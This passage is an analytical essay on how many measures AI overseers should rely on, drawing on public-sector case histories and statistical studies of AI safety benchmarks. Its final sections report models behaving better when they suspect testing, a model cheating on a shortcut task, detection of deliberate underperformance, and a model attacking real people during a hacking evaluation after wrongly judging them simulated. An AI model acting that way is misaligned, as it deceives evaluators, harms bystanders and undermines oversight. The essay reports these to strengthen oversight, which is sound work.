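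Later evidence suggests that the response is real but modest. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found in 2017 that European banks with low leverage ratios took somewhat more risk ahead of a minimum requirement, but that the additional capital more than offset the added risk. International regulators now use both the leverage ratio and a risk-weighted requirement. The risk-weighted requirement constrains banks that hold many risky loans, and the leverage ratio constrains banks whose models understate their risks. This supports using two measures that are hard to cheat in the same way, rather than the shortest possible list.

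The EU's AI Act already uses a crude measure of this type. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A regulator can check this number without deciding how dangerous the model is, but a developer might use better methods to match the capability of models above the threshold while staying below it. Capability tests could catch such a model, while the threshold covers models whose developers have tested them poorly.

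### One prominent target in English emergency departments

A single target can do a lot of good even when people distort their work to meet it. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14 per cent, as the Institute for Government, a British think tank, reported in 2021.

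Some of the hospitals' responses looked like gaming. An unusual number of patients left the department just before the four hours were up, and doctors admitted more people to wards, which was expensive. But the economists found signs that the shorter waits, rather than the additional admissions, had saved lives. Their estimate would be wrong if they misjudged how long patients would have waited without the target, which they inferred from the pattern of waits further from the deadline.

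The waiting-time target for emergency departments was harder to evade than the two-year limit on waiting for an operation, which hospitals had met by postponing consultations. The emergency clock starts when the patient arrives, and a long wait can itself be dangerous, so even a hospital that cared only about its figures would help patients by treating them sooner.

The closest equivalents in AI are targets for safeguards. A company could promise to run at least 99.9 per cent of its outside traffic through its biology filters, or to fix any serious way of bypassing them within a week. Meeting either target would reduce risk directly, whatever the company's motives. A target for a model's score on virology questions is much less useful, because the company could meet it by testing half-heartedly. The hospital evidence doesn't show how many such targets a company should have, because English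 hospitals had many other targets at the same time.

### Targets and diagnostic tests

Most of these organisations had a reason to raise their scores. Doctors earned money, hospitals faced government pressure, and managers were pursuing goals they had set. Most AI evaluations are diagnostic, meaning that they inform a decision and nobody is supposed to improve the result. The French study is therefore of little relevance to adding a 27th evaluation to the 26 that Anthropic used for its four thresholds in September. It applies more to adding commitments that compete for the same engineers, such as new safeguards, security measures and deadlines on a safety roadmap.

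A diagnostic test can become a target without anyone changing the test. This happens when a bad result would delay a release, when managers start to compare teams by their scores, or when a regulator treats a passing score as proof of compliance. The people who run the test then have a reason to care about the score. An overseer who adds a test should therefore decide whether it is meant to inform or to bind, and keep the binding tests few enough for the company to work on all of them. The main drawbacks of a long list of purely diagnostic tests are their cost and the time it takes to read the results.

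Minchin, who worked at the body that advises the NHS on treatments, said that anyone planning to remove incentive payments to English doctors should at least monitor quality afterwards. The researchers could do so because practices kept recording the data. If an AI company drops an evaluation altogether, it has no such record, so a later model could get worse on that measure without anyone noticing. The company could instead take the test out of its main report but keep running it on the next few models, which would cost very little for an automated test. It could then publish the result if it changed sharply.

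## Case histories from government: cutting targets and finding who was responsible

British governments have cut their lists of targets several times since 1998, usually while promising to stop micromanaging. Auditors and academics kept track of what happened to the measures ministers cut and whether the ones they kept were any good. They found that the cuts often didn't last and that shorter lists weren't necessarily better.

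### From 560 targets to 30 agreements

In 1998 the Labour government introduced Public Service Agreements, in which departments promised the Treasury results, such as less child poverty, in return for their budgets. The 30 agreements set in 2007 each had several indicators, so the common summary that objectives fell from about 600 to 110 and then to 30 compares different things. The National Audit Office's *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010) has more comparable figures.

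| Spending review | All targets and indicators | Specific targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 560 | 305 |
| 2000 | 160 | 84 |
| 2002 | 127 | 71 |
| 2004 | 106 | 56 |
| 2007 | 152 | 40 |

Specific targets set both a level and a date. In 2007 the government cut the number of these from 56 to 40 but increased the whole list from 106 to 152. A minister could truthfully claim to have fewer targets even though the government was measuring more.

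The number 30 was a political compromise, so it is not evidence of how many targets a government can manage. According to *Performance measurement* (Talbot, 2017), the chancellor, Alistair Darling, wanted to abolish the agreements, but the prime minister, Gordon Brown, stopped him.

The auditors also judged 58 per cent of the data systems behind the surviving indicators fit for purpose, a third in need of strengthening and 10 per cent unfit. For 36 per cent of the indicators, they found it unclear or debatable what would count as success. The government had promised a "world-class" skills base, for example, without defining the term or including an indicator that ranked Britain against other countries. An indicator for the efficiency of the criminal justice system tracked budgeted rather than actual spending.

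The National Audit Office thought the shorter lists were mostly an improvement because they helped the government set priorities. But its figures don't show that having fewer indicators made them more reliable. Only 30 per cent of the data systems were fit for purpose under the 2002 review, which had a shorter list than the 2007 one. The auditors found that data systems tended to improve when departments kept them from one review to the next, while new systems started without those improvements. An AI company benefits from retiring tests that every model passes, but if it replaces its tests every few months it may have the same trouble, because it will always be relying on tests whose flaws nobody has had time to find.

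The Foreign Office used to rely on its own staff abroad to judge whether international institutions were getting better at preventing conflict. On the auditors' advice, it began putting the staff's judgments to a panel that included an outside expert and officials from other departments. AI companies could use similar panels, for example to review the expert ratings behind Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons.

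The Institute for Government's *Performance art* was more positive about the slimmer system. It drew on interviews with more than 100 politicians and practitioners in 2008 and concluded that the changes had improved performance management, partly by reducing micromanagement. However, the new system began in April 2008 and the research ended that November, so the interviewees had little experience of it.

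### Where the cut targets went

Two months before the government was due to announce the 30 agreements, Talbot (2007), in *Slimming down the targets*, warned that the old targets might move down a level. Each agreement would have a "delivery agreement", in which all the main organisations involved signed up to their own targets. For child poverty, that could mean targets for hundreds of public bodies.

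In 2007 the government also gave each department its own strategic objectives, with their own indicators. The National Audit Office examined 547 data systems for these objectives and rated 17 per cent of them, about 93, unfit. It found only 15 unfit systems among the 153 it examined for the 30 top-level agreements, so a review of the agreements alone would have missed most of the unfit systems. The Treasury had developed the top-level measures first, and many departments did not publish their own objectives until just before the reporting period began.

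The coalition government that took office in 2010 scrapped both sets of targets, which its two parties had criticised in opposition. Talbot then counted the targets in the new business plans of 17 departments and published the results on a University of Manchester blog. These departments had 95 strategic objectives under Labour, compared with 510 targets in 2011 and 395 in 2012 under the coalition. The Department of Health's count rose from 3 to 33.

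The comparison probably overstates the growth. Labour's 95 objectives each had several indicators, which is why the auditors had 547 data systems to examine. Many of the coalition's targets, by contrast, were single tasks, such as completing a reorganisation by a certain date. A count of indicators might even have shown a fall. Talbot draws a more modest and safer conclusion, that abolishing the targets changed their names and type more than the amount of measurement. Officials at the National Audit Office told him privately that they had seen very little change in the performance data that government collected.

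Local government started with a longer list. According to the Lifting Burdens Task Force, 80 per cent of a council's reporting went to central government. In 2008 ministers replaced an estimated 1,200 indicators with 198. Each area agreed up to 35 targets from these with central government, and also had some compulsory targets for schools. Two years later the coalition abolished these local agreements too. The figure in its announcement, *Councils' red tape cut as 4,700 Whitehall targets slashed* (2010), includes each indicator once for every area that had adopted it. There were about 150 areas, so a typical council's list became about 31 targets shorter.

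The local government secretary, Eric Pickles, let councils keep or drop those targets and replaced the 198 indicators with a single list of the data that central government needed. Councils still have to supply that data. By July 2026 the list contained 142 datasets, according to *Local Outcomes Framework* (Kemkaran, Collins and Beer, 2026), a report to a committee by Kent County Council's leaders. A dataset can hold many figures, so these totals don't show whether councils report more or less than they did in 2008.

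An AI company could cut its metrics in the same ways, by moving tests from the system card into an internal document, or by grouping forty results under five headings and announcing that it now has five measures. To find out whether anything has changed, an overseer would need to count metrics at the same level of detail before and after the cut, and ask what staff have stopped doing.

### Why lists grow back

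In a short essay, *Only a Very Few Priority Measures*, Robert Behn (2007), who teaches public management at Harvard, offers an explanation for why lists of measures grow. He compares the process to burning petrol, which nobody can reverse. Once the measures matter, every unit wants one of its own as a sign that its work is important. Outside groups want measures of what they care about, and researchers want measures that let them compare agencies. Each request is reasonable, a manager who has accepted two or three can hardly refuse the next, and nobody asks the manager to drop one.

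Part of the reason is that whoever proposes a measure bears little of the burden it adds. Behn imagines a two-hour meeting on twenty measures, which leaves six minutes for each. If twenty people attend, adding six minutes for another measure takes two hours of their combined time, but only six minutes from the person who proposed it. The competing experts in Persson's model crowd one another out for the same reason. Behn adds that a manager who controls the agenda can start with the good results and run out of time before the bad ones.

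The essay contains no data, and Britain's Public Service Agreements, which went from 560 targets to 106 in six years, contradict the claim that lists can't shrink. But ministers had to want those cuts, whereas a series of sensible requests is enough to make a list grow. The sunset clauses that Gasser and colleagues proposed for AI evaluations would make cuts the default.

Behn recommends keeping the long list but putting a very few priority measures at the front of every report and the top of every agenda. This resembles publishing all forty test results with the experts' ten marked. The manager then has the difficult job of telling colleagues that their measures are not among the priorities.

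English local government again has a long list of metrics. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils, published its *Local Outcomes Framework* in February 2026, with 16 outcomes for the government to track in each area. Kent's leaders counted 133 metrics, including 17 placeholders for data that did not exist yet. On MHCLG's list, another 17 belong to two outcomes, local prosperity and child poverty, that provide context and will not be used to judge councils. That leaves about 99 metrics for judging councils, a few of which appear under two outcomes.

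In the foreword, the minister, Alison McGovern, promised to shift central government away from micromanagement. Miller (2026), in *The local outcomes framework comes with risks*, instead sees the framework as a tool that lets Whitehall intervene. The government has at least tried to limit the burden on councils by using mostly existing data. It also promised not to intervene on the basis of a single metric alone, according to APSE's *New Local Outcomes Framework for England* (2026), a briefing from an association of councils. This protects councils from one misleading figure, but they can't tell how many bad figures would lead ministers to intervene.

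Kent's leaders worried more about who was responsible for each metric than about how many metrics there were. District councils rather than the county council are mainly responsible for housing there, but the national framework does not separate the two, so people could blame the wrong council for a poor result. Kent's own performance reports name an accountable politician or director, while under the framework the whole council is accountable, possibly along with its partners. Even a list of ten metrics could leave responsibility unclear in this way.

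### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. Thompson rejected two common answers. Blaming the person at the top can punish someone who played no real part and excuse those who did. Blaming the whole group treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the decision through. He would instead ask what each person did or failed to do, whether it contributed to the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse officials who should have known.

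In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens described four ways to assign blame in a large organisation. One can blame the organisation itself, its leader, all its members equally, or each person according to their own part. Fining an AI company holds the organisation responsible, while requiring the chief executive to approve a release holds the leader responsible. Blaming each person for their own part is the fairest, but it requires a record of who knew what and staff who are free to object.

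Extra metrics can therefore help or hurt. If each team runs one test and nobody has to judge the whole, every added test spreads responsibility across more people. But a record of each test's date, its result and who received that result makes Thompson's questions easier to answer. An overseer with few records might find no evidence against anybody.

Jonathan Koppell's *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005) examines a different source of confusion, that people mean different things by "accountability". It distinguishes five meanings, using the case of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. The last column of the table adds examples from AI.

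| Meaning | Question | Example in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did the organisation disclose what it did? | A system card |
| Liability | Did it face consequences? | A fine under the EU's AI Act |
| Controllability | Did it do what its superiors wanted? | An order to withdraw a model |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | California's duty to publish a framework |
| Responsiveness | Did it meet people's needs or demands? | Protecting the public from a dangerous release |

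An organisation that tries to satisfy all five, or keeps switching between them, may end up satisfying none. Koppell called this "multiple accountabilities disorder". A company could have the same problem if customers want fewer refusals, a regulator wants stricter filters and investors want an early release. Publishing more metrics would not settle whom the company should obey. The two British inquiries described next show both kinds of confusion among people whose job was to keep others safe.

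### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument, with supporting evidence, that it was safe enough to use. Writing the safety case should have exposed the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found the safety case full of errors. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

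In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases. They were too long and repetitive, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. They also gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they cost too much for the risks involved. The other nine shortcomings had more to do with how people wrote and used the safety cases. For example, authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditors checked the process but not the substance. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed, and none of the crews or engineers there had helped to write it.

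The length of the document was therefore mainly a symptom. People who assumed that the aircraft was safe would probably have missed the danger in a ten-page document too, but the length may have made their mistake harder to catch. Forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or reduced when the manufacturer handed over the supposedly complete safety case and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Putting that percentage on the first page would have added another metric, but it might have stopped the officials from signing.

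Responsibility was spread among three organisations. According to *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In another speech, to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference, Haddon-Cave said that the ministry's organisation, rules and safety processes were so complex that it was difficult to tell who was accountable for what. This supports the complaint about many hands, although the complexity came from much more than safety measures. While the safety case was being written, the ministry was also merging organisations, outsourcing work and absorbing budget cuts. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* treats these as causes in their own right.

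Haddon-Cave still criticised ten people by name: five at the ministry, three at BAE Systems and two at QinetiQ, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. With the documents and the authority to question people, an investigator could trace responsibility that had been obscure beforehand. This came too late to help the crew, so an AI regulator would do better to settle who is responsible for each risk before a release.

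Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them in a shorter form. He recommended one concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks. He meant the new name to remind writers that they were managing risks and could not assume safety. The regulator would own the document, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would help to write it. Like Behn, he shortened what senior people read and kept the detail elsewhere.

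He also warned about diagrams that start from the claim that a system is safe and break it down into smaller claims. They can become so complicated that readers are reassured without being persuaded of anything, and the people who draw them may work backwards from the conclusion. This is a risk for Anthropic's numbered argument about models escaping control. Numbered claims help critics only if someone outside the drafting team has the time and authority to challenge them.

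### Mid Staffordshire and the other regulators

Between 2005 and 2009, staff at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands neglected patients, leaving some in soiled bedclothes and failing to help others eat or drink. The barrister Robert Francis led a public inquiry into why the bodies that oversaw the hospital had not stopped the neglect. His 2013 report made 290 recommendations in 1,782 pages (ITV News, *Key recommendations of NHS Mid Staffordshire public inquiry*, 2013).

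Several bodies oversaw the hospital. A local trust bought its services, a regional health authority supervised its performance, the Healthcare Commission checked standards of care, and a regulator called Monitor judged whether the hospital was run well enough to become a more independent "foundation trust". Francis found that these bodies failed to share what they knew and tended to assume that monitoring or intervening was someone else's job. Monitor granted the hospital foundation status in February 2008. The Healthcare Commission, which had its own concerns, opened an investigation into the hospital the following month.

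Adding overseers can make oversight worse. Suppose a single regulator that knows nobody else is watching has a 60 per cent chance of catching a serious problem. Four regulators working equally hard and independently would catch it 97 per cent of the time. But if each relies on the other three and does less, so that its own chance falls to 20 per cent, together they will catch it only 59 per cent of the time. The break-even point is just above 20 per cent, so four regulators are better than one unless they slacken a great deal. California, New York and the EU will gain from receiving the same AI incident reports only if each one reads them.

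Francis blamed the hospital's board for concentrating on national waiting-time targets, its finances and foundation status rather than on providing acceptable care. The problem was mainly what these few prominent goals left out, not how many there were. In Koppell's terms, the board did what its superiors wanted and failed to respond to patients. Multitask theory also predicts this kind of neglect. But a waiting-time target did save lives in other hospitals' emergency departments.

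At least one measure did indicate a problem. Figures published in 2007 showed 27 per cent more deaths at the hospital than expected for its mix of patients. Managers and the regional authority concentrated on whether the hospital had recorded its patients' illnesses wrongly, which can distort such figures. It was reasonable to check for recording errors, but they should have checked the wards without delay. A shorter list of indicators would not have helped, nor would a longer one if the same people could still explain away the results.

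Francis did not blame the failure on any one person or organisation. He argued that blaming individuals would encourage the illusion that removing them was enough. His 290 recommendations included a single regulator for both finances and the quality of care. The number of recommendations also illustrates how lists grow after a disaster, when nobody wants to leave out a precaution.

Neither inquiry can show how often long lists cause failures, because governments order inquiries after disasters. Nobody investigates the bulky safety case of an aircraft that never crashed, or the many regulators overseeing a good hospital. In both cases, though, people had evidence of danger before the disaster, and none of them was clearly obliged to act on it.

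### Nuclear reactors and a published table of responses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to create that obligation. Its Reactor Oversight Process began at all American nuclear power plants in 2000, replacing an assessment system that critics had found subjective. It uses fewer than twenty indicators per reactor, reported quarterly, including measures of emergency shutdowns, backup system reliability, coolant leaks and staff performance in emergency drills.

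Each indicator has a colour. Green means that the operator can deal with any problem itself, and white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious results. The indicator for unplanned shutdowns turns white at more than three per 7,000 hours of operation, yellow at more than six and red at more than 25. Inspectors' findings also get colours, based mainly on how much a fault raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. A finding is green if the increase is less than one in a million and red if it is more than one in 10,000.

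A published table, the Action Matrix, links the colours to the NRC's response. In simplified form, the original version worked like this.

| Results | Response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections only |
| One or two white, in different safety areas | An extra inspection of the cause |
| Two white in one safety area, or one yellow | A broader inspection and a meeting with senior regional staff |
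| One red, several yellow, or a long-lasting problem | A far larger inspection and possibly formal orders |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

This is an "any one test" trigger rule, except that a single bad result leads to a closer look rather than a shutdown, so a false alarm leads only to an inspection. The NRC can depart from the table but must justify doing so, and outsiders can see when it relaxes the rules. It later raised the threshold for the broader inspection from two white results in one area to three, and critics could object because they knew the old threshold.

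The NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant, and they carry out a routine programme of inspections even if every indicator is green. The NRC uses the indicators to help decide how much more inspection to do.

The main criticism is that almost everything is green. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 99 per cent of the process's indicator results since 2001 had been green. The best-known embarrassment came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The plant's indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

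The NRC's defenders reply that green was never supposed to mean excellent. The agency set many of the boundaries between green and white from plants' records in the mid-1990s, so that only about the worst 5 per cent would fall outside green. Plants then improved, but the boundaries stayed the same. If each of 17 indicators had an independent 5 per cent chance of turning white, 58 per cent of reactors would have at least one white indicator at any time. With a 1 per cent chance, 16 per cent would. Fewer white indicators could reflect safer plants or operators who had learned to manage the numbers, and the colours alone don't show which. Industry representatives themselves warned that counting manual shutdowns might make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor when that was the safe thing to do.

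The auditors' other figures support the reply better. Inspectors had made more than 4,000 findings, and 97 per cent of those were green as well. Yet 79 of the 103 reactors had received extra oversight at some point in about five years, because each reactor produces hundreds of results in that time and a single white result is enough to trigger extra oversight.

Davis-Besse is a harder case because the inspections failed as well as the indicators. The NRC had received photographs of rust-coloured acid deposits on the reactor lid almost two years before workers found the hole. Inspectors can make up for gaps in a short list of indicators only if they look for what the indicators leave out.

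The NRC also had two advantages that AI regulators lack: decades of operating records from about a hundred similar reactors when it set its boundaries, and a legal right to put staff inside the plants. No AI regulator could yet choose seventeen numbers with the same confidence or check them on site every day. But a regulator could publish a table of responses before it has good thresholds, starting with events that are easy to recognise. For example, the table could require an outside inspection within a week if a company finds that traffic has bypassed its biology filters.

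## Statistical studies of AI safety tests and of scores that combine them

America's nuclear regulator had decades of operating records when it chose its indicators. AI regulators have few accidents to learn from, but researchers can run the same tests on dozens of models and compare the results. A test adds little to the comparison if it ranks the models in nearly the same order as another test. When two tests of the same danger produce very different rankings, a company can quote the more favorable result. Researchers have found the first problem in tests of general ability, which largely produce the same rankings, and the second in tests of safety, which often produce different rankings even when they share a name.

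Most of this research uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheaper and more public than many of the evaluations in a system card, and researchers have mostly run them on models older than today's best. The exact figures may therefore not hold for companies' private tests.

### One label for different quantities

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018. It places only seven in its most used tier and classes the code repositories of 137 as stale. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many tests people still maintain or rely on.

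Safety tests may use the same name for scores that measure different things. In one benchmark, a "safety score" records whether a model withholds forbidden information. In another, it is an equally weighted score for safety tailored to individual users, and in a third it is a weighted score for medical safety. If one company reported a safety score of 90 on one of these benchmarks and a rival reported 85 on another, a reader could not tell from the scores which company's model was safer.

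Conversely, a single test sometimes produces several numbers that look like separate evidence. The NESSiE benchmark gives a model pairs of cases in which it should withhold information from one person and provide it to another. It then reports how often the model was safe, how often it was helpful and how often it was both. A model that refused everybody would score 100 per cent for safety and zero on the other two measures. The combined figure is useful because such a model cannot score well on it, but a report that lists all three numbers still describes only one test.

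Solanke calls the field's main problem fragmentation, not scarcity. The evidence is a set of examples, which show that labels clash but not how often. Solanke acknowledges that a systematic count of these clashes would make the case stronger.

Scoring rules can also discard information that an overseer needs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass-fail rate that ignores severity. A model that once told an offensive joke could get the same score as one that once explained how to make a nerve agent.

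### Safety tests that track general ability

In 2024 the main worry was that safety tests might really be measuring general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between models, and this score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

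Many safety tests ranked models in much the same order as general capability did. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's conversation matches human preferences, had a rank correlation with capability of 0.79, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a safety test and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". They also warned that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety test good.

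Later work confirms that ability tests overlap heavily. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one underlying factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in ten standard benchmarks across 156 models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), five components accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in 32 benchmarks. For comparing models, 32 ability scores therefore give little more information than five well-chosen numbers would.

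The link between safety test results and general ability now looks less uniform than Ren and colleagues' results suggested. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found only a weak relationship between that tendency and general capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model had more general knowledge in the language (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed the averages for each model and each language. This suggests that a model's general knowledge in a language can't explain its safety in that language. It doesn't refute Ren and colleagues, who compared models with one another, because removing each model's average removes the differences between models.

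Even for a single safety test, the correlation with general capability can depend on the scoring rule. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. When they gave both kinds of record equal weight, models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. When they rescored the same answers by counting only how often models correctly labelled the safe records, the correlation fell to 0.16.

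R-Judge's usual score has a worse defect, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would outscore five of the 21 real models. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so the program would catch every unsafe record and be right in 52.7 per cent of its alarms. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. An overseer can find flaws like this with little effort by calculating what a useless strategy would score.

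### Tests of the same danger that disagree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the tests by the concept each was supposed to measure. Among tests of bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, correlations within a group were often close to zero or negative. The pattern held for both older and newer models.

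Two refusal tests can correlate weakly without either being flawed, because they may measure different kinds of refusal. A model may be good at refusing to help with weapons, for example, but poor at refusing to write insults. In that case both tests are worth keeping, but neither measures refusal in general.

How a test was scored predicted its similarity to other tests better than its subject did. Tests judged by another AI model resembled one another whatever they were about. A regulator who wanted to check the result of a refusal test might therefore learn little from a second refusal test with the same kind of judge.

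BBQ, a widely used bias test, may measure reasoning more than bias. It describes an ambiguous situation, such as a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may name the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests, and that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report with a new model. Dropping a few other tests from such a report would do less harm than relying on BBQ.

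Tests of AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, also give conflicting results. The table shows scores for four of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues ran on three such tests. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Clears harmless records | Resists instructions hidden in data | Avoids completing harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
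| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best score of all 18 models on harmful tasks and the worst on harmless records, because it labels almost everything unsafe. The harmful-task score also measures only how much of the task an agent completed, so an agent can appear safe because it lacked the ability to finish.

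*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while four random rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks cover different dangers, so their rankings can differ without any of them being wrong, but a company can't use just one to show that an agent is safe in general.

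Correlations between safety tests can be misleading when few models are compared. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between clearing harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 in 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A regulator comparing the latest models from five or six companies has an even smaller sample, and shouldn't drop a test because it seems to duplicate another in that sample.

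### Fewer questions or fewer tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies by number of models, suggests where tests could be cut with the least damage. The researchers collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and analysed them with a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47 per cent of the variation, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. The researchers interpret the three factors as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context, though they say they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

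Individual questions were far more redundant than whole tests. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set, at 97 to 99 per cent lower cost. Replacing all eight tests with one number, however, would lose about half of the differences between models. An overseer with a limited budget should therefore shorten the tests before dropping any.

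A plain average of the eight tests would also count some behaviour several times. Five of them give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and only one for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would score 100 on each of the five and zero on the other, for an average of 83 across those six. A usable model that handled 80 per cent of both kinds of request correctly would average 80 and rank lower.

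### A flaw that every test can share

Correlations between rankings can't reveal a flaw that affects every model and test in the same way. If all models behaved better whenever they noticed they were being tested, their scores would rise together, but the rankings might not change.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic has measured how often this suspicion affects what a model does, counting a transcript only if readings of the model's internal state connect the suspicion to a specific choice. In one audit, 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this criterion, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The pseudonymous blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

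An experiment by another blogger suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

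More tests of the same design would make such an error harder to see. Suppose a model cheats in 34 per cent of real tasks but in only 7 per cent of tasks it recognises as tests. One test with 100 runs would give a rate of about 7 per cent, give or take 5 points. Combining ten such tests would still give about 7 per cent, but with a margin of less than 2 points, so the overseer would be more confident in the wrong rate.

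The money would be better spent running one test twice, changing only whether the model has reason to suspect it is being tested. The difference between the two results estimates the size of the flaw. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead told models to be extra cautious under evaluation, then looked for improbable patterns of answers and for sudden changes from a model's earlier results. Together the two checks caught 94 to 97 per cent of the runs with this instruction, although the first also flags about one honest model in ten. The models were only following an instruction, so a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be much harder to catch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports signs from tests of unreleased models that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are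 weakening.

### Evidence from real use and from people

Other kinds of evidence can fail for different reasons. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

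The investigators recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think the situation isn't real. Good behaviour deserves less credit then, since the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test. An overseer who averaged the two kinds of result would miss this difference.

Records from ordinary use avoid much of the problem. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points to medicine, where doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects after a product's release. An American database of such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change of dosage for boys aged 12 to 17. AI companies could similarly use reports of harm to find out which of their earlier tests were misleading. But these reports arrive after people have been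 harmed, so they can't replace testing for a danger that might kill thousands at once.

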